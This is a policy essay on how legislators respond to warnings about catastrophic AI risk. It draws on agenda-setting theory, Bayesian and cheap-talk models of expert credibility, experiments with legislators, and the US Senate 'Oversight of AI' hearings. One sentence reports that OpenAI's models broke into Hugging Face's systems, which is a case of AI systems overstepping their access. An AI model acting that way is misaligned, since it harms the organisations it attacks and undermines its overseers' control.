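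They also argued that AI risk had few "publics", meaning groups with more than a passing interest in an issue. People who live near an airport have an obvious reason to organise against noise, but the possible victims of a future AI system don't know who they are, and the danger seems abstract and uncertain. Publics have since formed around AI, including parents' groups, artists and people who live near data centres, but mostly around harms that people have already experienced.

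The choice of remedy also affects who takes part in the debate. Perry and Uuk compare a basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI with a set of AI safety standards. The basic income would move large amounts of money between social classes, so it would probably become a national fight. Safety standards would interest few people beyond regulators, experts and the companies concerned. Both could reduce the same risk, but an advocate would need different allies for each.

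Some of Perry and Uuk's advice is about persuasion. They suggest that people worried about extinction could work on nearer-term problems first to gain access to politicians. Campaigners against autonomous weapons got little coverage when they warned of "armed quadcopters", and much more after they made a short film about "slaughterbots". But Perry and Uuk also ask whether dramatic framing might backfire, for instance by encouraging an arms race or bad policy. That worry seems reasonable, since a legislator who later feels manipulated may stop listening.

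The essay contains no data on legislators, and its authors sympathized with the cause they were advising. A general weakness of the multiple streams framework is that anyone can find a problem, a solution and some politics behind a law after it has passed. Schiff applied the framework more strictly by counting focusing events in federal documents, and he found few that involved social harm. But we can't tell from his count what would have happened if officials had paid attention to more of them.

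### Long calm and sudden change

Kingdon's framework suits a capital where ideas and politicians come and go, but it is less good at explaining why a policy can stay the same for thirty years. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) uses punctuated equilibrium theory to explain this stability. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the theory in the early 1990s and set it out with James True in a chapter included in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006).

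The theory starts from the premise that attention is limited. A person can think hard about only one thing at a time, and Congress as a whole can handle only a few prominent issues at once, so it leaves most subjects to policy subsystems. Each subsystem consists of the committees, agencies, interest groups and experts that regularly deal with one area. Together, these subsystems can handle thousands of issues at the same time, making small adjustments with little publicity.

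A policy monopoly is a subsystem that a single interest dominates. It has an institutional structure and a simple, attractive image of what the policy is for. As long as outsiders accept the image, they have no reason to interfere, and the monopoly can absorb pressure for change. Baumgartner and colleagues compare this negative feedback to a thermostat. If the image changes, people who used to stay away may decide that the subject concerns them too. They bring in others, and the growing attention attracts still more people. A modest event can then have large effects.

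They give federal crime policy as an example. Until the late 1960s, the federal government left most crime policy to the states. Then press coverage, congressional hearings and the share of Americans who called crime the country's most important problem all rose together, while riots broke out in many cities. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Crime had been rising, but the authors put more weight on the growing sense of insecurity. They can't say whether the press, the public or Congress moved first, because each reinforced the others.

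Civilian nuclear power is a better comparison for AI. Its policy monopoly was strong while people associated reactors with progress and technical expertise, but the monopoly began to collapse when opponents spread images of danger and environmental damage. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and abolished its own joint committee on atomic energy in 1977, before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the worst at an American commercial reactor.

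Punctuated equilibrium is more hopeful than multiple streams for people who want action on a harm that has not happened. It predicts that legislators might ignore the danger for years and then respond quickly without a catastrophe, because enough people had changed their minds about what the technology is. The order of events in the nuclear case supports this. However, opponents of nuclear power could point to Hiroshima and the known effects of radiation, whereas people who warn about superintelligence have mostly had arguments, experiments and films.

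AI as a whole never had one policy monopoly. In 2017, commerce committees dealt with self-driving cars and armed services committees with military AI, and all of them could accept an image of AI as useful innovation. ChatGPT's release drew in party leaders, presidents and committees that had taken little interest before. These new participants could redefine the subject, and some called it a threat to children or to human survival. This looks like the start of a punctuation, but the theory can't predict when legislation will pass, or whether any will. Baumgartner and colleagues note that reform often fails at the decision stage, after an issue has reached the agenda.

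American institutions make the outcome even less predictable. Separate chambers, courts, agencies and states give opponents many places to block a proposal and supporters many places to try again. California passed a law on catastrophic risk when there was no federal equivalent. New bodies created by Congress or a state usually survive after the public loses interest, so a short burst of attention can have lasting effects.

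### Alarm and boredom

The economist Anthony Downs was more pessimistic about public attention. In *Up and down with ecology* (1972), he argued that most domestic problems in the United States go through a cycle. At first, experts or interest groups are alarmed but the public isn't. Then a dramatic series of events, or something else, makes people notice, and they are both frightened and confident that the country can solve the problem. Gradually they realise what a solution would cost, and that many people benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Some get discouraged, some avoid thinking about it, and others get bored. Finally the issue gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals.

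Downs thought that problems of this kind usually hurt a minority much more than everyone else, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting in themselves, or no longer are. Job losses from AI could fit this description if they fall on a few occupations while most people enjoy cheaper services.

Human extinction fits Downs's description less well, because it would hurt everybody, while he describes problems that hurt some people more than others. But people have even less reason to keep thinking about a harm that nobody has suffered yet. Many people already benefit from AI, and limits on it would take away some of those benefits. The subject is exciting at first, but a warning that a journalist found shocking in 2023 is hard to present as news three years later if the catastrophe hasn't happened.

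Downs's cycle would therefore predict a wave of alarm about a future catastrophe, followed by declining interest as people learn what prevention would cost, even if the danger stays the same or grows. One of his generalisations does not apply to AI. He wrote that conditions are usually far worse before the public notices a problem than by the time it does, which may be true of poverty or malnutrition. But if the risk from AI depends on how capable the systems are, it could be higher after the public has lost interest than during the alarm.

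*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's idea against organisational activity in the US government, such as the creation of agencies, and found that this activity peaked during or immediately after the period of greatest public concern. Advocates who wait for better evidence may therefore find that nobody is interested by the time they have it. But legislators who act when concern is highest know less about the problem and may create an institution that is hard to redesign. Downs noted that institutions created in such periods almost always persist and often do some good, as the Office of Economic Opportunity did after the public had lost interest in the war on poverty.

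AI in general has not yet gone through the whole cycle. The share of parliamentary speeches that mentioned it was still rising in early 2026. One reason may be that AI is many issues under one name. When interest in faked videos fades, interest in chatbots or data centres can replace it, and the total keeps growing. Attention to extinction risk could easily fall while the total rises.

### Choosing where an issue belongs

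New issues have no assigned committee. Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for strategically choosing which existing policy area to place an issue in. Political scientists already used "venue shopping" for choosing between institutions, such as going to court after losing in a legislature. Subsystem shopping is a choice of subject, and it can happen within a single legislature. A bill on facial recognition can be presented as a police bill, a schools bill or a privacy bill, and the choice affects which interest groups get involved and how the parties react.

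In 2019, Idaho passed a law on the software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. Representative Chaney, a Republican, had sponsored a bill that would have required the tools to be free of bias, and some supporters told the House judiciary committee that the software could lead to racial discrimination. Representative Hartgen denied that the bias existed. The state's association of criminal defence attorneys also opposed the bill, which its witness called a "solution in search of a problem". The association thought the existing bail system was unfair to poor defendants and that the software might help replace it.

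Chaney and his allies then talked less about bias and more about secrecy. They argued that the public should be able to see how much weight a program gives to each factor. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Because this example had nothing to do with crime, it helped present the bill as being about how the state uses software on its citizens, and some legislators who had been opposed became interested. After a narrow committee vote, Chaney agreed to amend the bill. The final version dropped the requirement to show that tools were free of bias and kept public access to the documents, with no exception for trade secrets. The legislature, which had a large Republican majority, passed it unanimously.

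The American Bail Coalition, a trade association of bail insurers, was a less obvious supporter of the bill, and its executive director was central to drafting and amending the text. Bail insurers lose customers when courts release more defendants without bail, so an established industry wanted to regulate the technology that threatened it. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that disrupted industries can lead Republicans to support regulation they might otherwise reject, particularly when AI developers have not yet learned to lobby.

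Legislators can use the same method for catastrophic risk. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would put testing of advanced AI in the Department of Energy, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, and so would treat the issue partly as national security. Others might treat it as consumer protection or product liability. Each choice attracts allies but also subjects the issue to the habits and legal limits of the agencies involved, and the resulting law can fail to address the original problem. The Idaho law, for example, no longer required anyone to show that the software was fair.

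Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, so their cases show how subsystem shopping can succeed but not how often it fails. State legislators in 2019 already agreed fairly widely that AI's social risks were a concern, so finding a friendly policy area may have been easier then than it is now, when companies lobby more and the parties have firmer positions.

### Whose attention Congress follows

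All these theories give the public some role in setting the agenda, but they don't say how large it is. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tried to measure it for AI. He collected 4,895,518 public tweets from 2017 to 2019 with the hashtag "#AI", 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. He used keyword lists to find three frames: innovation (economic growth and productivity), ethics (matters such as bias, privacy and safety), and competition (rivalry with other countries, above all China).

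Schiff turned each set into a weekly series and tested whether Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did. The table shows how much congressional tweets changed when public tweets rose by one standard deviation, roughly the size of an ordinary fluctuation. The p-value is the probability of seeing a relationship at least this strong by chance if none existed, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

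| Subject | Baseline congressional tweets a week | Extra tweets | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Public attention predicted congressional attention to AI in general and to its economic side, but not to ethics or competition. The pattern was similar for newspaper coverage, but the effects were smaller. Ethics still grew from almost none of Congress members' AI tweets in early 2017 to about half by the end of 2019, while its share of public tweets rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%. The members' interest in ethics must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from researchers, advocacy groups or one another.

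"Predicted" is a statistical term here and means less than "caused". Suppose a company announces a new product on Monday, enthusiasts tweet about it on Tuesday, and a congressman's office tweets about it on Thursday. The public's tweets would predict the congressman's, even though he never saw them and was responding to the same announcement. Schiff's main test is even weaker evidence of causation, because it compares tweets from the same week and can't show who tweeted first. In that test, congressional tweets also predicted public ones, though the increase was only 2.4%.

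Schiff therefore ran a second test that included the public, Congress and the *Times* together and measured how attention in earlier weeks affected attention in later ones. Public attention still came before congressional attention, accounting for about 9 or 10% of its variation, and Congress had no such effect on the public. This makes it unlikely that members of Congress were leading the conversation, but it does not rule out a common cause. Schiff warns against a firm causal reading because he did not measure focusing events or elections.

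The result on ethics is also inconclusive. The estimate of 13.1% is not statistically significant, but this does not rule out an effect, and the margin of error is wide enough that the true effect could be as large as the one for innovation. With only about two congressional tweets on ethics a week, the study would have trouble detecting anything but a strong relationship.

People who used the hashtag were not typical voters either, and many were probably enthusiasts or worked in technology. Catastrophic risk had no separate frame, and Schiff observes that an "AI safety" frame became more popular later, so the public's influence on that subject remains unmeasured.

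Studies of other issues suggest that legislators respond more to attentive groups than to the general public. Schiff cites work by Pablo Barberá and colleagues on 100 policy topics, which found that the general public did not lead Congress but that more attentive groups, including each party's own supporters, had a modest influence. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports similar results from more than 122 million tweets in 2018 and 2021. State legislators responded to members of Congress and to constituents, particularly partisans who followed state politics closely. Local media had a moderate effect, while presidents and national outlets had no substantial effect. If the same pattern holds for AI, a few committed voters who raise extinction with their own party may have more influence than many who mention it to a pollster.

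### Two years until the next election

Politicians also think about their own futures. Perry and Uuk write that many policymakers look only as far as the next election, which for a member of the House is never more than two years away. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this affects the way they treat the risk of a rare disaster.

Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill a million people and has a 1% chance of happening each year. The chance that it happens during a legislator's two-year term is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. A law could halve the yearly risk. Suppose also that a factory with 2,000 employees in the legislator's district has an 80% chance of closing during the same term, and that a subsidy would reduce that to 40%.

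| | Catastrophe | Factory closure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in two years if the member does nothing | About 2% | 80% |
| Chance in two years if the member acts | About 1% | 40% |
| Average harm prevented | About 9,900 deaths | 800 lost jobs |
| What voters probably see after action | Nothing | A factory that is still open |

The law on catastrophe is far more valuable when judged by the average harm it prevents. But members will most likely face voters who have seen no catastrophe, whether they support the law or oppose it. Raising the toll to 100 million deaths would make the law a hundred times more valuable without changing what voters are likely to have seen. By contrast, the factory's workers know whether they still have jobs, the local newspaper will report who arranged the subsidy, and an opponent can hold a press conference outside the gates if the factory closes.

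The catastrophe is harder to ignore over a longer period, because its probability rises to about 6% over a senator's six-year term and about 18% over a twenty-year career. Legislators also don't always follow the incentive in this example. Some care about what happens after they leave office, or think that preventing mass death is their job.

There is good evidence that the incentive exists. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared American counties' votes in presidential elections with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about 15 dollars of later damage. Voters have many chances to learn the value of preparing for floods and hurricanes, which happen every year, but would have far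 fewer chances to learn the value of preparing for an unprecedented AI disaster.

Governments sometimes act before a harm is visible, even when an industry has to pay. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, predicted that the chlorofluorocarbons in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. In 1977 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency power to deal with the threat, and the next year federal agencies banned most uses of the chemicals in spray cans. Scientists first reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. However, manufacturers had other ways to make spray cans and consumers hardly noticed the change, whereas nobody has found such a convenient substitute for advanced AI.

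Polls on AI can mislead about electoral pressure, because most measure what people think about AI and few measure how much they care. In a survey that Perry and Uuk cite, 82% of Americans agreed that AI and robots should be managed carefully. Almost any politician could agree with that, and 96% of the state legislators in Jacobson and colleagues' survey did. The Pew Research Center found in June 2025 that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and that 10% were more excited than concerned.

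Half of Americans were worried about AI, but hardly any considered it the country's most important problem. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name that problem without giving them a list. In 2025, about 1% or fewer named anything to do with advances in technology, far behind the government, immigration and the economy. The question is a severe test of salience, since people can be seriously concerned about an issue and still name another. These polls also predate the 2026 election campaign, so they don't measure how much voters cared by that November.

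Even if salience rises, legislation may not follow at the same speed. In the second of the *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Jones, Heather Larsen-Price and John Wilkerson compared the problems people named in Gallup polls with different kinds of government activity. The activity reflected public priorities more strongly where institutional resistance was lower. A committee chair can hold a hearing within weeks, while a law must pass both chambers and usually needs the president's approval. Growing public worry about AI should therefore produce hearings well before statutes.

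Low public attention has one advantage for people who want rules on catastrophic risk. Perry and Uuk think that short electoral horizons matter mostly for prominent subjects such as healthcare and education, and that experts have more influence over obscure technical ones. A safety standard that voters haven't heard of may neither win nor lose votes. But the companies it applies to will know about it, and they may be the only ones who contact legislators about it.

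## When does an expert warning change what legislators do?

Few legislators can check whether AI might kill everyone, so they have to judge an expert's warning partly by who is giving it and what that person stands to gain or lose. Probability theory and game theory can show how much a warning should change their minds, but only under simplified assumptions. Political scientists have run experiments on legislators to test whether information changes what they read and which bills they support.

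### How much a warning should change a belief

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the expert would give this warning if the danger were real, divided by the probability that they would give it if it were not real. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the warning should not change how likely legislators think the danger is.

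Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. The odds are then 2 to 98, or about 0.0204. The table shows the effect of three possible warnings, using invented numbers.

| Who gives the warning | Chance of the warning if the danger is real | Chance of it if the danger is not real | Likelihood ratio | Legislator's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An executive whose company may gain from the attention | 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 2.6% |
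| An independent academic | 40% | 10% | 4 | 7.5% |
| An employee who resigns and forfeits money | 4% | 0.5% | 8 | 14% |

For the academic's warning, the new odds are 0.0204 × 4 = 0.0816, which is a probability of 0.0816 / 1.0816, or 7.5%. The executive's warning barely changes the probability, even if it is sincere, because the legislator would have been likely to hear it whether or not a catastrophe was coming. The resignation has the largest effect, but the legislator should still think a catastrophe probably won't happen.

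The result also depends on the legislator's initial estimate. A legislator who began at 10% would be at 47% after the resignation, and one who began at 0.01% would be at 0.08%. Both could reason perfectly about the same hearing and still vote differently on the same bill.

Hundreds of signatures on an open letter may amount to far fewer separate warnings, because the signers may be relying on the same evidence. If three academics had each reached their conclusion from different evidence, the legislator could multiply their likelihood ratios (4 × 4 × 4 = 64) and arrive at a 57% chance of catastrophe. But if all three had relied only on the same paper, they would share any mistake in it. After hearing one of them, the legislator should expect the other two to agree whether or not the danger is real, so their warnings would have ratios close to 1 and the estimate would stay at about 7.5%.

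The signatures on a real open letter are only partly independent of each other. A signature adds some evidence if the signatory has checked the argument, but very little if they signed out of trust in Geoffrey Hinton, and the 2023 statement on extinction doesn't show which signatories did which. It also leaves out everyone who refused to sign, which matters because scientists in the field disagree so widely. The survey by Grace and colleagues does include people who disagree, although many of them will have read the same papers, so their answers aren't fully independent either.

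### What an expert with an agenda can convey

The ratios in the table are guesses about people's motives. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, the economists Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much an expert can convey when the expert and the listener both know that their interests differ. Economists call this cheap talk, because the expert gives up nothing by sending a message and the listener can't verify it.

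In the simplest version of the model, the severity of a risk is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The expert knows the number and the legislator doesn't. The legislator chooses how strict a law should be, also from 0 to 1, and wants the strictness to match the severity. The expert wants the law to be stricter than that by a fixed amount, the bias *b*. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the law's strictness and the strictness they want.

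An expert with a bias of 0.05 who knows that the risk is 0.50 wants a law of strictness 0.55. If the legislator believed exact numbers, the expert would report 0.55. The legislator would expect this and subtract 0.05, so the expert would report 0.60, and the numbers would soon become meaningless. Broad categories such as "low" and "high" can remain informative, because an expert who exaggerates by a whole category may get a law much stricter than even they want.

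An expert whose number falls exactly on the line between two categories must be indifferent between the two laws that would follow. This makes each category 4*b* wider than the one below it. All the widths have to add up to 1, and the narrowest must be greater than zero. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) derives from this the condition for *N* different messages to be credible:

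2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

With a bias of 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the expert can credibly send three. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses the same model to benchmark the honesty of language models, gives a formula for the width of the lowest category, which is about 0.13 here.

| Message | Actual severity | Strictness the legislator chooses |
|---|---|---|
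| "Low" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Moderate" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "High" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

If an expert knows that the severity is 0.40 and wants a law of 0.45, saying "moderate" leads to a law of 0.30 and saying "high" leads to a law of 0.73. The honest answer, "moderate", gives a result closer to what the expert wants, so the legislator can believe it.

When experts known to favour strict rules call a risk low, the legislator learns quite precisely how low it is, but a risk they call high could be anywhere in the upper half of the scale. They have no believable way to add that a particular risk is at 0.95. If their bias is 0.25 or more, the legislator can't trust even a choice between two messages, and so ignores them completely, however much they know.

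If the expert is known to want looser rules, the categories are reversed. With a bias of 0.05 in that direction, "high" would cover only the range from 0.87 to 1, making it a much more informative warning. Legislators may not know which way an AI executive is biased. Regulation would restrict the executive's own company, which might suggest a preference for looser rules. But if Andrew Ferguson of the FTC is right about executives' commercial motives, legislators should discount their warnings as they would an alarmist's.

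The model leaves out that nobody knows how severe the risk from AI is, that legislators can only guess at an expert's bias, and that an expert who expects to testify again next year has a reputation to protect. Lying can also have direct consequences for the expert. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and verifiable disclosure, where people can withhold information but can't lie about it, at the other. Witnesses before the Senate Judiciary Committee swear an oath, which makes it risky to lie about the results of a company's safety tests. The oath does much less to deter lying in a forecast about extinction, because it is hard to prove that someone doesn't hold the opinion they state.

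Incidents are easier to verify than predictions. In September 2026, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Senator Josh Hawley had sent OpenAI a letter after the company disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The letter asked 16 questions about the attack and the company's response, which Hawley could ask without first deciding whether to trust anyone's prediction.

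### Resignations and other costly signals

An expert can make a warning more credible than cheap talk by doing something that would be too expensive for a person who didn't believe it. A manufacturer's warranty works this way, because it costs more to offer on a product that breaks. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' shares, but he didn't know that when he refused, so his refusal was still a costly signal.

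Outsiders often find it hard to judge how much an expert sacrificed to issue a warning. Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI, but he was 75 and also said it was time to retire. A younger engineer who quits may move to a well-paid job at a rival laboratory or become well known as a critic. Someone who leaves over a quarrel with a manager can also cite safety without giving up anything more.

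A resignation can prove that someone is sincere without proving that they are right. Suppose 30% of a laboratory's staff would believe there was a serious danger if there were one, and 10% would believe it if there were not. Even if a legislator knew for certain that an employee sincerely believed in the danger, the likelihood ratio would be only 3, and the legislator's estimate would rise from 2% to about 6%. The ratio of 8 in the earlier table therefore assumes that people inside the company are not only honest but also have evidence that makes their beliefs unusually accurate.

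If a company has 5,000 employees and one in a thousand would leave in alarm whatever the facts were, a legislator would learn almost nothing from five such resignations. A resignation like that of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic engineer, is more informative if the person can describe what they saw. This is one reason the employees who signed the 2024 letter on the right to warn wanted companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism.

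Staying in a job is much weaker evidence that the danger is small. Employees who stay keep their salaries, and some stay because they think they can make the company more careful.

### Experiments with legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested how legislators respond to information about AI. In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each office received one of six versions at random, with an invitation to a webinar on AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave neutral facts with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank. Each type had two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about social and ethical effects.

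The researchers then counted how many offices clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails, and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories worked better. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. Ethical emails did as well as economic ones among both Democrats and Republicans. This is surprising because innovation dominated the federal documents that Schiff studied.

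These are relative increases. If 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email (an invented figure), 128 would have responded to the facts and 134 to the stories. The experiment didn't measure persuasion, although an article by Schiff and Schiff for the London School of Economics describes stories as just as "persuasive" as expert information. A person may click on a link about a wrongful arrest because they are curious or already agree, and in many offices the person clicking was probably an assistant.

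The emails also didn't mention extinction, so the study can't show whether a legislator would open a message about it. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more than the others. If this was because the subject was new to them, novelty might help people who warn about superintelligence, but few legislators are now hearing about AI for the first time.

A story that gets a legislative office's attention may also reduce the legislator's support for the policy, so measuring support can give a less encouraging result than measuring clicks. In *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories can reduce state legislators' support for early childcare policies, though childcare is a very different subject from AI.

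The best evidence that expert information can change what legislators do comes from a study of bills about military veterans. The political scientist Adam Zelizer worked as an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus of an unnamed southern state legislature. In 2015 he prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each of about 75 legislators four of them, chosen at random. Each legislator got about a page of research and a total of roughly 15 minutes of discussion. Because the briefings were assigned at random, Zelizer could compare support for each bill between legislators who were briefed on it and those who were not.

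Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, found that legislators were 60% more likely to cosponsor a bill if he had briefed them on it. In an interview with Grossmann (2022), in *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, he put the effect at about one extra cosponsor for every 20 legislators he talked to. When he criticized a bill that had a drafting flaw, the legislators he briefed became less likely to cosponsor it and to vote for it, so they were responding to what he told them and weren't just being polite to an intern.

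Zelizer went back in 2016 to see whether the information spread. Legislators in that state shared offices in pairs, and their assistants sat in the same room and talked all day. He estimated that for every five legislators who came to support a bill because of a briefing, about three more did so because their office mate had been briefed.

Briefings mostly persuaded legislators who were already inclined to agree. Those who were unlikely to support a bill stayed unconvinced, so giving everyone better information widened the gap between the two groups. The effects were also largest when the person giving the information was similar to the person receiving it, much as Crawford and Sobel's model predicts. An AI researcher known for wanting to stop the technology might therefore have the least influence on legislators who are not already inclined to agree.

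More cosponsors don't guarantee a law. One of Zelizer's bills would have helped students in military training who were running out of scholarship money because their extra classes counted towards a limit. The cause was popular, but the bill failed because it would have cost perhaps half a million dollars a year and the state had no money to spare. By comparison, rules on advanced AI could cost companies billions.

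Zelizer warns against applying his estimates to prominent or partisan issues, on which legislators already know more and have firmer positions. That was a good reason for caution about AI even in 2022, and AI is far more prominent now. Catastrophic risk might be an exception if legislators have heard a lot about AI but little about losing control of it.

Members of Congress also learn from one another. Christian Fong, in the same programme as Zelizer, described a study of members who joined a committee mid-session, usually because someone had died, resigned or moved. Colleagues who had often cosponsored the new member's bills began to vote with that member about four more times a session on the committee's subjects. They already agreed 73% of the time, so the extra votes removed a fair part of their remaining disagreement. Fong thinks these colleagues were relying on someone they trusted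 who had become better informed. If so, an AI researcher who convinces one respected committee member may indirectly reach several others.

### The Oversight of AI hearings

The experiments involved private emails and meetings. A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee heard experts in public, in six hearings titled "Oversight of AI" between May 2023 and September 2024. Senator Richard Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee, and Hawley was its senior Republican.

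Blumenthal opened the first hearing, on 16 May 2023, by playing a speech that ChatGPT wrote and another program read in an imitation of his voice. He said that perhaps his biggest nightmare was the loss of huge numbers of jobs, according to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Hawley asked whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb.

Blumenthal reminded one of the witnesses, Sam Altman of OpenAI, that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the "greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman had written this in a blog post in which he also argued that an indifferent machine might wipe people out, but Blumenthal suggested that he "may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Altman answered the question about jobs, describing GPT-4, OpenAI's latest model at the time, as a tool that people control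 and predicting that the jobs of the future would be better.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry who was sitting beside Altman, told the senators that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear. He added that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". When pressed, Altman talked about causing "significant harm to the world", which he thought could happen in many ways.

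Senator Blumenthal interpreted an explicit warning about human survival as a warning about jobs, which were already his main concern. A warning that doesn't explain how the harm would happen can be misread this way. Altman could have corrected him but didn't, so the misunderstanding wasn't only the senator's fault.

By the second hearing, in July, Blumenthal was talking about superhuman AI that might be only a couple of years away. The statement on extinction had come out two weeks after the first hearing, and one of its signatories, Yoshua Bengio, testified at the second alongside Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The experts' warnings may well have changed how Blumenthal saw the problem. But he also said that members of the public kept using the word "scary", and he may have been responding to them.

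In 2023, Altman proposed that the government license and test models above some threshold of capability. On 8 May 2025, he testified to a different Senate committee alongside executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that they urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach, and calls this a notable shift for some of them. Fortune (2025) also contrasted Altman's testimony with his earlier call for a licensing agency, and noted that the new hearing was all about winning the global AI race. Altman may have changed his mind about licensing for good reasons, but he gave up nothing by stating either position, and each suited the occasion. A senator who had raised their estimate of the danger because Altman asked for regulation in 2023 would have had to wonder in 2025 whether his request had been good evidence of it.

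### Did the industry teach senators what to think?

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach goes further and argues that the industry shaped how senators understood the whole subject. She analysed about 15 hours of testimony from the six hearings, sorting passages by theme. She found that industry witnesses repeatedly presented AI as enormously beneficial, as inevitable, and as a way for the United States to promote its values against China's. In her account, senators took up all these ideas, which made strict limits look futile or un-American.

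Some of her examples are convincing. Altman told the senators that AI might one day help cure cancer and tackle climate change, but that current systems couldn't do so. Two months later Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out the qualification. He also said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. Bengio and Russell, who testified that day, had both signed the letter calling for a pause.

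The evidence that these ideas came from the industry is weaker. To show that senators adopted the belief in inevitability, Leach quotes William Dally of the chip company Nvidia saying the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing, in May 2023, and Dally at the third, in September, so Booker can't have got the phrase from Dally's testimony. He could have picked it up from the industry somewhere else, but people also use the cliché for almost any new technology.

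People outside the industry also believed in huge benefits. One of the most extravagant claims Leach quotes, that AGI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion, came from Russell, an academic who had signed the call for a pause. Leach sees this as a sign of how widely people shared the industry's outlook. It could equally mean that thinking AI will be extremely powerful can lead an expert to believe in both the benefits and the dangers.

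Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", and her text counts ten of sixteen. Her appendix, however, lists 21 witnesses:

| How the appendix classifies them | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry together with academia or research | 3 |
| Formerly in the technology industry | 2 |
| Everyone else (academics, media, government) | 8 |

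Industry witnesses are a majority only if Bengio, Marcus and people who had left their companies are counted among them. That count is hard to defend when the question is whose interests the witnesses served, since Marcus told the senators that the big companies' plan amounted to "Trust us" and asked why anyone should. Even the eight from industry didn't all want the same thing. Three ran small companies that dealt with deepfakes and could expect to sell more if Congress worried about fake audio and video.

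The final hearing, on 17 September 2024, was called "Insiders' Perspectives". The witnesses were Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell, William Saunders and David Evan Harris (transcript in Hendrix, 2024). Toner had been on OpenAI's board when it briefly removed Altman, and Saunders had resigned from the company's technical staff. Saunders told the senators that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, and that AGI might be only a few years away. Senators had no way to test the forecast, but they could ask OpenAI about the access controls.

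Leach's argument doesn't depend entirely on the headcount. The chief executives got the most publicity, companies also lobby senators in private, and a witness who runs a famous laboratory may have more authority than two professors. But her method can't separate the industry's influence from beliefs the senators already held, because she chose representative quotations and didn't compare them with what they had said before 2023. Hawley and Blumenthal also reached conclusions that most AI companies would not have chosen, including the compulsory testing in their 2025 bill.

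### What ControlAI learned from its briefings

ControlAI is an advocacy organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Between late 2024 and May 2025, Leticia García Martínez, one of its policy advisers in Britain, briefed more than 70 members of the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures, usually with a colleague. She reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one in three agreed to support a public statement that acknowledged the risk of extinction and called for regulation of the most advanced systems.

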